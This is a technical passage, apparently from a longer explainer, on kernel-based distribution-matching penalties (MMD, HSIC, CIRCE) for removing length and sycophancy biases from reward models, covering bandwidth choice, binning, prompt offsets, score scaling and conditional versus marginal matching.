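Here the means differ by 1, so the result is 1/100. Other differences between the distributions have almost no effect on it. If every score in one group is 0 and the other group's scores are −1 and 1 equally often, the means are equal, and the squared MMD is 0.35 with σ = 1 but only 0.00007 with σ = 10. The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic at σ = 10, but in practice a penalty that uses it does little more than match the means.

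The approximation also shows that the penalty weight λ can only be interpreted together with the bandwidth. Once the bandwidth is wide, making it ten times wider requires a λ 100 times larger to penalize the same difference in means equally.

### How the penalty moves scores

Gradient descent on the penalty pulls each score towards the scores in the other group and pushes it away from the scores in its own. For a Gaussian kernel, the force between two scores a distance d apart is proportional to

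(d / σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The force between two scores is zero when they coincide, strongest when they are one bandwidth apart, and negligible beyond several bandwidths. In the worked example with σ = 1, the long response that scored 1 exerts no force on the short response with the same score. The long response at 2 pulls that short response up, and the short response at 0 pushes it up. For the short response at 0, the pull from the long response at 1 and the push from the short response at 1 cancel, leaving only a weak pull from the long response at 2.

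The table gives the estimates and the upward force on each short response, which is the negative gradient of the biased estimate. The forces on the long responses are the mirror image.

| Bandwidth σ | Biased estimate | Unbiased estimate | Force on the score of 0 | Force on the score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

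When the bandwidth is far too small, each score is similar only to itself and to any scores exactly equal to it. The biased estimate is large, but small changes in the scores do not alter it, so its gradient is zero. When the bandwidth is far too large, all scores in a group receive nearly the same small gradient, which shifts the whole group without changing the shape of its distribution.

A bandwidth can also become too small for the gap between groups. If all short responses scored 0 and all long ones 10, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 would give a squared MMD of almost 2, the highest possible value, but practically no gradient. The penalty would then provide little training signal even though the bias was severe. A Laplace kernel is less vulnerable because its gradient shrinks as exp(−d / ℓ), whereas the Gaussian kernel's exponent contains the squared distance.

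### Choosing the bandwidth

The most common rule for choosing σ is the median heuristic, which sets it to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled sample. In the worked example the six distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so σ = 1. Gretton and colleagues use the rule as a compromise between the very small and very large bandwidths at which the estimate loses its information, and they say that how best to choose the bandwidth is an open research question. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call the rule a safe choice in many circumstances but note that there is little theory to explain why. Reward model scores have no fixed unit, so it is useful that the rule ties the bandwidth to their current spread.

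The median distance can still be a poor choice of bandwidth, because it reflects the overall spread of the scores rather than the scale on which the groups differ. If scores range over 20 points but the groups differ only in how tightly their scores cluster within a one-point interval, the median distance will be far too wide to detect the difference.

Another option is to add several Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. The squared MMD for the sum is the sum of the separate squared MMDs, so it is zero only if all of them are. In the example with groups at 0 and 10, adding a kernel with σ = 10 would restore a usable gradient. Seldon makes tools for monitoring machine-learning models, and the documentation for its change-detection software describes averaging the kernel over several bandwidths, or using the median heuristic if the user specifies none. In a plain sum, a kernel's contribution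 shrinks roughly as 1/σ² when σ is large, so the narrower kernels dominate unless the analyst gives the wide ones more weight.

### Kernel comparisons from MinDiff

The most direct evidence on these choices comes from research on fair classifiers. In *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) introduced MinDiff, a framework that adds such penalties to a classifier's loss. Google released it as a software library in 2020. In the accompanying post, *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, Prost and Beutel (2020) report that Google had used it to improve several content-moderation classifiers. They had moved to penalties because adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect the group from the classifier's output, too often made models degenerate.

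Prost and colleagues trained a small neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They measured fairness by the gap between men and women in the false positive rate, the share of lower earners whom the model classified as higher earners. They applied the penalty only to lower earners, which is one half of conditional matching. Without the penalty, accuracy was 84.5% and the gap was 0.12.

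Prost and colleagues compared an MMD penalty with an older penalty on the correlation between predictions and sex. The two performed similarly at small weights. At larger weights, the MMD penalty brought the gap in false positive rates below 0.01 with accuracy still above 83%, whereas the correlation penalty never got it below 0.02, even as accuracy fell to about 65%. Prost and colleagues suggest that the correlation penalty matches only the mean and variance, but zero correlation with a two-valued group label requires only equal means. Equal means do not ensure equal false positive rates, which depend on how many predictions exceed a threshold. An MMD penalty with a very wide bandwidth should have the same weakness, since it also reduces to a comparison of means.

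The kernel's shape mattered much less than its bandwidth, and Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results. Prost and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−d² / l²), so their kernel length l equals σ√2. The best trade-off came with l between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. Smaller values reduced accuracy sharply, and the false positive gap was smallest at intermediate values. However, they held λ fixed while varying l, so a wider kernel also meant a weaker penalty, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

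Prost and colleagues also tested the method in two production systems. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with the MMD penalty, which reduced the disparity without hurting performance on the main task. The other system, a recommender, is closer to a reward model because its penalty applied to pairs of items. The penalty discouraged the difference in score between a clicked and an unclicked item from depending on the difference in their group membership. The correlation penalty had cut the gap in ranking accuracy between groups by 60%, and the MMD penalty cut the remaining gap by 65%.

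The TensorFlow library's defaults suit probabilities and do not transfer directly to rewards. Its documentation gives a default kernel length of 0.1 and recommends starting with the standard deviation of the predictions. If reward scores typically lie a point or more apart, a length of 0.1 gives almost no gradient. The reference page for *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.MMDLoss* also describes an option to transform predictions before matching them, for example by converting a classifier's raw outputs to probabilities, but notes that regression models may do better without one.

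### Settings for text classifiers and reward models

In their experiments with BERT, Veitch and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10, batches of 1,024 examples, and penalty weights from 0 to 128. They computed the MMD on the logarithms of the predicted label probabilities rather than on the network's raw outputs, or logits, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities.

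A bandwidth of 10 is wide for log-probabilities. On a two-label task, a prediction that gives the first label a probability of 99% and one that gives it 1% have log-probabilities that are 6.5 apart. If the bandwidth is σ in the formula above, the kernel similarity of these opposite predictions is still 0.81, out of a maximum of 1. The penalty would then have compared mainly average log-probabilities, and the improvements that Veitch and colleagues measured would be evidence for matching averages more than for matching whole distributions. They chose the MMD "for concreteness" and note that any technique that enforces the right independence would work in principle.

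Wang and colleagues mention Gaussian kernels as an example but give no bandwidth for their reward models. Without the bandwidth, their penalty weights are hard to interpret or reuse, and readers can't tell whether the penalty matched the shapes of the score distributions or only their averages. It is also unclear what the penalty compares, because they define it on the model's internal representation of a prompt and response but apply it to the scores in the final training objective.

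### Matching scores or representations

A reward model's representation is a vector of several thousand numbers, and the model's final layer, a linear head, computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores, because they are a function of the representations. Matching representations is therefore a stricter requirement than matching scores. With finite batches and a single kernel, however, it can control the scores less well than matching them directly.

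One reason to compare scores rather than full representations is statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose a representation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' means differ by one standard deviation in a single coordinate. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth equals the typical distance between points, about 90, the squared MMD is 0.00007. For groups of 512, this is less than three times the standard deviation that the unbiased estimate would have if the groups did not differ. If that coordinate is the score and the penalty compares only scores, using a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is 0.18, more than 100 times the corresponding standard deviation. Real representations have correlated coordinates, so the gap between the two results would be less extreme.

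The bandwidth is also harder to set in many dimensions. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* cites experiments in which tests had poor power when the bandwidth grew more slowly than the square root of the number of dimensions. The median heuristic's bandwidth grows at about that rate, so it usually avoids this problem. But *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives an example with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel where the heuristic makes the squared MMD shrink exponentially as dimensions are added. A wider bandwidth would have made the decline much slower.

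MMD can detect differences between distributions even in high dimensions. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-expression data from normal and tumour tissue, with 12,600 measurements per sample and only 25 samples per group, and their best MMD tests missed the difference about 1% of the time. A test's power depends on whether the difference is spread over many coordinates or confined to a few, and a reward model could acquire a length bias through a single direction in its representation.

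A small penalty on the representation can still allow a large difference in reward, because a linear head can magnify a difference that barely changes the kernel's value. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is 0 for short responses and 0.01 for long ones, and nothing else differs. With σ = 1, the squared MMD is 0.0001, so the penalty is almost zero, but a head that gives this coordinate a weight of 100 turns the difference into a full point of reward. If the penalty compares scores instead, no head magnifies the difference afterward, and a difference of 0.01 with β = 0.1 would change the policy's odds by only about 11%.

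Deka and Sutherland (2022) address this problem in *MMD-B-Fair*, a paper on fair representations. They argue that, ideally, no kernel should be able to distinguish the groups, which would mean searching for the most revealing kernel throughout training. In their experiments, a grid of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths was enough. Using several bandwidths makes it harder for a network to retain group information at a scale that a single kernel would miss.

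Matching scores constrains only one direction of the representation. A model could record response length exactly in one coordinate and give that coordinate no weight, and another linear head could then recover the length perfectly. This does not affect a policy that trains only on the scores, but it would matter if developers later retrained the final layer without the penalty, because the new head could use the length information.

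## Bins, batches and reward offsets in the training penalty

Wang and colleagues train their reward model by minimising

−E[ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ] + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of scores among responses in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of the M bins, and MMD stands for the squared distance. Veitch and colleagues wrote their penalty for a binary Z, which gives only two groups to compare. Length takes hundreds of values, so Wang and colleagues divided it into 10, 20 or 30 bins.

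The preference loss compares two responses to the same prompt, while the penalty compares responses to different prompts. This mismatch causes some practical problems, and having too few responses in each bin causes others.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of preference pairs. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the training code sorts all the responses into bins by length. The code then computes the squared MMD between the scores in every two bins and adds up the results. It multiplies this total by λ and adds the preference loss to get the full loss, which gradient descent lowers.

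Suppose a batch has three preference pairs and three bins. The short responses score 0 and 1, the medium ones 1 and 2, and the long ones 2 and 3. The chosen response leads by one point in every pair, so the preference loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. With a Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 and the biased estimate, the squared MMD is 0.43 between short and medium, 0.43 between medium and long, and 1.16 between short and long. The total is 2.03. With λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.20 to the loss, but with λ = 10 it adds 20 and the preferences hardly count. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100. (As written, their sum counts each pair of bins twice, which is the same as doubling λ.)

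The final objective applies the penalty to scores, although Wang and colleagues first define it on the latent representation and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as acting on internal representations.

### The DPO version

Wang and colleagues also give a version for DPO, which has no separate reward model. A DPO policy has an implicit reward, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The appendix proposes to use this in place of the reward model's score, and the preference term does so. The penalty, however, contains the raw ratio:

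λ · Σ MMD(P_m(π/π₀), P_m′(π/π₀)).

Without the logarithm, the penalty would miss differences among responses that had become less likely and provide no useful signal about those that had become much more likely. With β = 0.1, implicit rewards of −1 and −3 correspond to ratios of about 0.00005 and 10⁻¹³, which any reasonable kernel would treat as equal. Implicit rewards of 1 and 3 correspond to ratios of about 22,000 and 10¹³, which are so far apart that a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 would give no gradient. Using the implicit reward itself would avoid both problems. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in all their experiments, so their results provide no evidence about the DPO version.

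### How many responses each bin gets

M bins form M(M − 1)/2 pairs of bins. In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 preference pairs, or 256 responses, with 16 pairs on each device. The table shows the average number of responses per bin for the whole batch and for the 32 responses on one device. The last row uses the same batch sizes with 60 bins, the number in their demographic experiment.

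| Bins | Pairs of bins | Responses per bin, whole batch | Responses per bin, one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 190 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 435 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

Matching chosen and rejected responses separately would halve the last two columns.

Comparing every pair of bins takes little computation. For a batch of 256 scores, every MMD can be calculated by averaging blocks of a single 256 × 256 table of kernel values. The statistical problem is harder. With 8.5 responses per bin and scores that have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two bin averages has a standard error of 0.48 points. Training can average out this noise over thousands of batches, but only if the estimate is unbiased. The biased estimate includes self-pairs, and the excess they add, summed over all pairs of bins, grows roughly with the cube of the number of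 bins. For standard normal scores with σ = 1, this excess is 1.5 with 10 bins and 43 with 30, even if the score distributions match perfectly.

If the code computes the penalty separately on each device, 30 bins may be far too many. If every bin held exactly one response, the biased estimate for two bins would be 2 − 2k(a, b), where a and b are the two scores, and the sum over pairs of bins would be a sum over all pairs of responses. That sum would be the same whichever response was in which bin, so the penalty would no longer depend on length and would only pull all the scores towards one another.

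The unbiased estimate needs at least two responses in each of the two bins being compared. If 32 responses fall at random into 30 equally likely bins, only about 34 of the 435 pairs of bins meet this condition on average. Wang and colleagues don't report which estimate they used or whether they combined scores across devices. Combining them would require little communication, since each device would share only one score and one bin number per response.

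### Choosing the bins

The number of bins also changes the meaning of λ, because the penalty is a sum over pairs and not an average. It can be rewritten as

Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′) = M · Σ MMD(P_m, P̄),

where the first sum counts each pair of bins once, the second runs over single bins, and P̄ is an equal mixture of all of them. With a wide kernel, this is approximately M² times the variance of the bin averages, divided by σ². If the score rises steadily with length, going from 10 equally filled bins to 30 makes the penalty about nine times larger. A λ of 1 with 30 bins is then comparable to a λ of 9 with 10 bins. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs would remove most of this dependence. Wang and colleagues varied λ and the number of bins together, and they report no results by number of bins, so their experiments don't show which number works best.

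A few bins are enough for a smooth length bonus, even though the penalty ignores differences within a bin. If lengths are spread evenly and the bonus is proportional to length, M equal-width bins leave 1/M² of the bonus's variance inside the bins, which is 25% with two bins, 1% with ten and 0.1% with thirty. Making the bin averages equal would remove this remainder too, because a proportional bonus can have the same average in every bin only if it is zero. Narrow bins are useful mainly for abrupt effects, such as extra reward for passing a 500-word minimum.

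The placement of the bin edges is a separate choice. Suppose response lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 200 words. Thirty equal-width bins up to 1,200 words would each span 40 words. On average, in a batch of 256, the first bin would hold about 46 responses, but 14 of the 30 bins would each hold fewer than two. The sum gives every pair of bins the same weight, so a 1,180-word response alone in its bin would count as much as the 46 in the first bin combined.

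Quantile bins avoid this imbalance because they hold equal numbers of responses, but they put the longest responses in one very wide bin. In the same example, that bin would start at 680 words and have no upper limit, so a bonus that began at 800 words would raise the bin's average but otherwise escape the penalty. A policy may well reach those lengths if it learns to write more. Wang and colleagues don't say where they placed their bin edges.

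### Offsets that the preference data leave free

*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that adding a constant C(x) to every score under prompt x does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, so no amount of preference data can determine this offset. The offset also does not change the policy's exact solution, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, e^(C(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are normalised.

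The offset does matter when comparing scores from different prompts or different models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when combining several reward models into an ensemble. If each model has its own offset for a prompt, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. The MMD penalty has a similar problem because each bin mixes responses to many prompts.

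The penalty can therefore apply to harmless offsets. Suppose factual questions get short answers and essay prompts get long ones. A reward model scores the better answer one point above the worse one under every prompt, regardless of length, but adds 2 points to every response under essay prompts. The short responses score 0 and 1, and the long ones 2 and 3. The squared MMD between the two groups is 1.16, as high as between the short and long responses in the earlier three-bin example. Removing the offset would not increase the preference loss, so the main harm is wasted training effort, unless changing the offset also distorts the score differences between responses.

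A more serious consequence is that offsets can reduce the penalty to zero while a length bias remains. Suppose a question has answers of 100 and 200 words, and an essay prompt has answers of 300 and 400 words. A reward model that gives one point per 100 words scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. With two bins divided at 250 words, the penalty is large. Subtracting 2 points from both essay scores leaves the scores 1 and 2 in each bin, so the MMD is exactly zero. But the longer answer to each prompt still scores one point higher, and with β = 1 its odds relative to the shorter answer still rise by a factor of 2.7.

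More bins would reveal the bias in this example, but not in general. Let a response's length be u + v, where u is the typical length for its prompt and v is the response's deviation from it. Suppose u and v are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. A reward model scores

q + b(u + v),

where q is the quality it can detect, unrelated to length, and b is the bonus per word. Subtracting an offset of 2bu gives q + b(v − u). For normal variables with equal variances, v − u is independent of u + v, so the scores now have the same distribution at every length. The penalty is zero for any kernel and any bins. The bonus within each prompt is still b per extra word.

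Since the offset doesn't affect the preference loss, this reward model can fit the preferences as well as an unpenalised one, with zero penalty. It therefore minimises the whole objective for every value of λ. If the variances are unequal, an offset of (b/ρ)u has the same effect, where ρ is the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts. To produce such an offset, the model must estimate typical length from the prompt. A language model can do this at least roughly, since an essay prompt calls for more words than a request for a date.

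Gradient descent may not find this solution, but the objective favours it. The penalty initially lowers both the length bonus and the scores under prompts with long answers. The preference loss then raises the bonus again, but nothing reverses the offset in those prompts' scores.

Offsets can affect the penalty less when each prompt contributes one response to every group. In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy data, exactly one response in each pair begins with the agreeing phrase, so an offset raises both groups' averages equally. It can still hide a difference between the groups by spreading the scores out. Suppose the phrase adds one point to a response's score, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a kernel bandwidth of σ = 1, the squared MMD is 0.18. If offsets raise the standard deviation to 10, the squared MMD falls to 0.00035, although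 the phrase still adds one point under every prompt. With the bandwidth set by the median heuristic, it falls to about 0.002, still nearly a hundredfold drop.

Offsets are more constrained in a DPO policy because its probabilities must sum to 1, so for every prompt the ratio π/π₀ averages 1 over responses drawn from π₀. But the training data contain only two responses to each prompt, and both ratios can fall together if other responses become more likely.

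### Centring scores within a prompt

One remedy is to fix the offsets during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add the term

η · E[ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² ]

to the loss, with a small positive η. The term is smallest when the two scores under each prompt are equally far above and below zero. *BaseReward* (2025) describes tests of the same kind of term in a reward model for text and images, with weights up to 0.1, and leaves it out of the default configuration. Preference accuracy would be a poor guide to its value here, however, because offsets don't affect accuracy.

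Another option is to subtract the prompt's average score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this to stabilise reinforcement learning, averaging over responses the policy generates. In reward model training, the simplest version subtracts the average of the two scores in each preference pair before computing the MMD. The chosen response's centred score is then half the score difference, and the rejected response's is the negative of that, so both depend only on differences within prompts, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

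Centring the scores alone does not reveal the bias. In the example with four answers, the centred scores are −0.5 and 0.5 under both prompts, so the two bins still match perfectly. The bias appears only if length is also measured relative to the prompt, because the shorter answers then both score −0.5 and the longer ones both score 0.5. Dividing responses into the longer and shorter of each pair also solves the problem of thin bins, since a batch of 128 preference pairs would put up to 128 responses in each group. This split would ignore how much longer one response is than the other, but one could bin the difference in length instead.

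Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use a relative attribute of this kind with a different penalty. They label each preference pair by whether the chosen response is longer, because predicting exact length from a model's representation is very difficult. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the difference between the two responses' representations, which cancels anything that depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss includes an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between the representations and the label. The bound is the average log-probability that the classifier gives each pair's true label, minus the average it gives to labels taken from across the batch.

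On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, this method reduced the correlation between score and response length from 0.533 to 0.468. The reduction is modest, but some of the remaining correlation may reflect quality or differences between prompts. Li and colleagues did not test their method against CRM, because Wang and colleagues had not released their code.

Demir and colleagues trained a policy using pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and wanted its responses to both prompts to earn the same average reward. A gap between the two averages could come from the responses or from the reward model's offsets. They therefore rewrote the responses to one prompt so that the demographic words fitted the other, and scored both sets under the same prompt. Any offset then applied equally to both sets. There is no equally simple rewriting rule for length.

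### Shrinking the scores

A reward model can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores. For two groups of normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and averages one point apart, the squared MMD with σ = 1 is 0.18. Dividing every score by 10 reduces it to 0.01 without changing any ranking. The length bonus and the reward for quality both shrink, and the ratio between them stays the same.

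Shrinking the rewards raises the preference loss on correctly ranked pairs, from 0.31 to 0.64 when a one-point lead falls to a tenth of a point. But a large λ, or a penalty summed over hundreds of pairs of bins, can outweigh this increase. Accuracy on held-out preferences would not reveal the shrinkage, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

Setting the bandwidth by the median heuristic makes the value of the MMD independent of the scale of the scores, since the bandwidth shrinks along with them. The gradient can still push the scores to shrink if the code treats the bandwidth as a constant when differentiating. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before computing the penalty, and differentiating through that division, avoids this.

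Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty matches bins of Z. Li and colleagues instead describe it as matching the chosen responses to the rejected ones, which would directly oppose the preference loss, and they warn that it may collapse the scores of groups that differ in function. Their criticism is therefore too strong as stated, though shrinkage could still produce a milder form of this collapse.

Changing the scale of the rewards also affects the policy, because the exact solution depends on r/β. Dividing all rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by c. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that removing a bias generally changes the scale of the rewards too. In the earlier example with a length bonus of ln 4 and β = 0.5, halving all the scores lowers the share of long answers from 64% to 31%. The policy looks less biased only because it has learned less from the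 reward model, and doubling β would have had the same result.

A fair comparison must therefore vary β for both reward models and compare the best combinations of quality and length each can reach. Wang and colleagues did this in their length experiment. They trained 15 reward models, one per combination of five penalty weights and three numbers of bins, and used each with KL coefficients of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, giving 60 policies. For the baseline, they trained 56 policies, varying the KL coefficient, the learning rate and an explicit length penalty. For the sycophancy and concept experiments, they report only one initial KL coefficient, 0.01, so those results cannot distinguish a smaller bias from smaller scores.

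Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt and ranked them with reward models trained with CRM at different penalty weights. Models with larger penalty weights ranked shorter responses higher. An offset or a change of scale can't alter the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so the penalty must have changed how the models compared those responses.

The penalty weight has no natural unit, since its effect depends on the bandwidth, the number of bins and the scale of the scores. Quinzan and colleagues suggest training a model without the penalty, deciding how much performance to give up, for example a 5% drop in accuracy, and then searching for the largest weight that stays within that limit. They propose a binary search on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 10,000. For a reward model, the limit should apply to the held-out preference loss as well as to accuracy, since the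 scores can shrink without lowering accuracy.

### Penalties that need no bins

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between the score and a continuous Z directly. It uses one kernel k for scores and another kernel l for lengths. For a batch, one common estimate is computed as follows:

1. Make a table of the score similarities k(rᵢ, rⱼ) for all pairs of responses, and a second table of the length similarities l(Zᵢ, Zⱼ).
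2. Subtract the row and column averages from each table and add back its overall average.
3. Multiply matching entries of the two tables and average the products.

HSIC is large if responses of similar length tend to have similar scores. With linear kernels, it is the squared covariance between score and length, so it detects only a straight-line trend. With characteristic kernels, it is zero only if score and length are independent, as *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes, so it can also detect a preference for medium-length responses.

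Binning is a special case of HSIC in which the length kernel is 1 for two responses in the same bin and 0 otherwise. If the bins have equal numbers of responses, HSIC is the sum of squared MMDs over pairs of bins, divided by M³. If the bins are unequal, HSIC gives less weight to those with few responses, so a lone 1,180-word response no longer counts as much as 46 short ones. With a Gaussian length kernel, similarity falls gradually as the difference in length grows. Responses of 299 and 301 words then count as nearly identical in length, whereas a bin edge at 300 words would separate them.

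The analyst still has to choose a bandwidth for length, which serves the same purpose as the bin width. If the bandwidth is too narrow, few responses count as similar, and if it is too wide, the penalty measures little more than a linear trend. HSIC also compares raw scores across prompts, so it has the same problems with offset and scale.

HSIC enforces marginal matching. To match chosen and rejected responses separately, one can compute it within each group. Conditioning on a continuous variable, such as a numerical quality rating, is harder because a batch may contain no two responses with the same value.

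For this case, Park and Muandet introduced the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020). At each value of the conditioning variable, it measures the distance between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Regression estimates these distributions from examples with similar values of the conditioning variable. Quinzan and colleagues use HSCIC as the penalty in their method, which accepts continuous, categorical and multidimensional attributes without bins. They tested it with attributes of up to 50 dimensions. In a reward model, one penalty could therefore cover length, formatting and an agreeing phrase together.

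HSCIC is expensive because two of its three regressions involve the model's predictions, which change at every step. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid this with a penalty called CIRCE, for conditional independence regression covariance. It rests on the fact that a prediction f is independent of Z given Y exactly when

E[ g(f) · ( h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y] ) ] = 0

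for all suitable functions g and h. The part in brackets is what remains of Z after removing whatever Y predicts about it. It doesn't depend on the model, so a single regression before training is enough.

Suppose Y is a quality rating, Z is length, and responses rated 8 average 300 words. A 400-word response with that rating is 100 words longer than expected. CIRCE penalises any association between the score and this excess. It also applies kernels to Z and to the score, so it can detect associations that would not show up using the plain excess.

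In Pogodin and colleagues' simplest simulations, HSCIC and CIRCE both removed nearly all the effect of changing Z, with the same loss of accuracy. When the conditioning variable had 20 dimensions, however, HSCIC failed completely, while CIRCE still worked. CIRCE also did better on images, though only slightly when the task was to estimate a camera's position regardless of lighting. None of these tests involved text or reward models.

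CIRCE also suggests a way to deal with prompt offsets, although it was not designed for that. If Y is a description of the prompt, one can regress length on Y before training. The residual is the excess length of a response over what is typical for such prompts. This excess averages zero for every prompt, so an offset alone has no association with it. An offset also cannot hide a bias. In the example with normally distributed lengths, the excess is v, and the score q + b(v − u) still rises by b for each extra word. The hard part is describing the prompt. Pogodin and colleagues assume that Y has relatively few dimensions, whereas a language model's representation of a prompt has thousands, and any error in the predicted length would make the penalty depend partly on the offset again.

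## Matching all scores or matching chosen and rejected scores separately

The penalty λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′) is a form of marginal matching, because it compares all the scores in one bin with all the scores in another. Conditional matching compares chosen responses only with chosen ones, and rejected responses only with rejected ones. Write Z = m for a response in bin m, Y = 1 for a chosen response and Y = 0 for a rejected one. The penalty then becomes

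λ · Σ [ MMD( P(r | Z = m, Y = 1), P(r | Z = m′, Y = 1) ) + MMD( P(r | Z = m, Y = 0), P(r | Z = m′, Y = 0) ) ].

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with both and called them "unconditional" and "conditional" CRM.

A reward model can incur one penalty but not the other. Suppose half of the responses in a dataset are long, and annotators chose 70% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones. A reward model gives high scores to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, regardless of length, so it satisfies conditional matching exactly. But it gives high scores to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of long responses and only 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of short ones, so marginal matching penalises it.

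To satisfy marginal matching, the reward model would have to give high scores to long responses less often than to short ones with the same label. For example, it could give high scores to only 50% of the chosen long responses and 10% of the rejected long ones, which would lower the overall share of long responses with high scores to 38%. This would correct a bias if annotators had favoured length for its own sake, but it could introduce a bias if they had not.

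### What each penalty assumes about annotators

Wang and colleagues derive marginal matching from a causal graph in which both the text and Z influence the annotator's choice. A direct arrow from Z to the choice represents annotator bias. They add conditional matching on practical grounds, because what usually matters is whether the policy can generate the chosen responses. They don't give a causal graph that implies conditional matching.

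When the text causes the label, Veitch and colleagues recommend marginal matching under confounding and conditional matching under selection. A direct effect of Z on the label also calls for marginal matching, because the label is then a common effect of Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect.

In preference pairs, a response's label also depends on its competitor, so the rule needs extra assumptions. Marginal matching is appropriate if quality is unrelated to length among all responses, chosen and rejected together. Conditional matching is appropriate if annotators ignore length, length is unrelated to the quality of either response, and a pair's chance of entering the dataset depends only on the two lengths and on which response won.

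A small example shows how these assumptions matter. Let every pair contain one long and one short answer, each equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other. Annotators always pick the better answer if there is one. Two different histories can then lead to long answers winning 70% of the pairs:

- **Annotators favour length.** When the answers are equally good, annotators pick the longer one 90% of the time.
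- **Selection favours length.** Annotators toss a coin when the answers are equally good, but whoever compiled the dataset discarded four in seven of the pairs that the short answer won.

The table gives the percentage of good answers in each group. A reward model that detects quality perfectly and ignores length would give high scores to the same percentage of answers in each group.

| | All long | All short | Chosen long | Chosen short | Rejected long | Rejected short |
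|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators favour length | 50 | 50 | 68 | 92 | 8 | 32 |
| Selection favours length | 60 | 40 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 |

If annotators favour length, this ideal reward model satisfies marginal matching but not conditional matching. A short answer rarely beats an equally good long one, so a short answer that did win is more likely to be good than a long answer that won. If selection favours length, the ideal model satisfies only conditional matching.

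The lengths and labels alone can't distinguish the two histories, because long answers win 70% of the time in both. Separate quality ratings or records of how the developers filtered the data could distinguish them. If both mechanisms operated at once, the ideal model would generally satisfy neither independence condition.

Confounding can also arise when annotators write their own prompts, because a trait of the annotator can then influence both the prompt and the preference (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). For example, programmers might ask more technical questions and also prefer terse answers.

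Conditional matching suits Wang and colleagues' sycophancy data better, even though their graph implies marginal matching. The researchers added the agreeing phrase based on which response was chosen, so among responses with the same label, the phrase is unrelated to quality. In their experiment, conditional matching reduced the phrase's frequency more than marginal matching did.

### Why no useful reward model satisfies both conditions

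Veitch and colleagues call the two conditions "generally incompatible". For preference data the proof is short. Let p_m be the share of responses in bin m that annotators chose. For any set A of scores,

P(r ∈ A | Z = m) = p_m · P(r ∈ A | Z = m, Y = 1) + (1 − p_m) · P(r ∈ A | Z = m, Y = 0).

If conditional matching holds, the two probabilities on the right are the same in every bin. Call them C(A) for chosen responses and R(A) for rejected ones. Subtracting the same equation for bin m′ gives

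P(r ∈ A | Z = m) − P(r ∈ A | Z = m′) = (p_m − p_m′) · (C(A) − R(A)).

If marginal matching also holds, the left side is zero. If Z and the label are associated, p_m and p_m′ differ for at least one pair of bins, so C(A) must equal R(A). This is true for every set A, so chosen and rejected scores have the same distribution.

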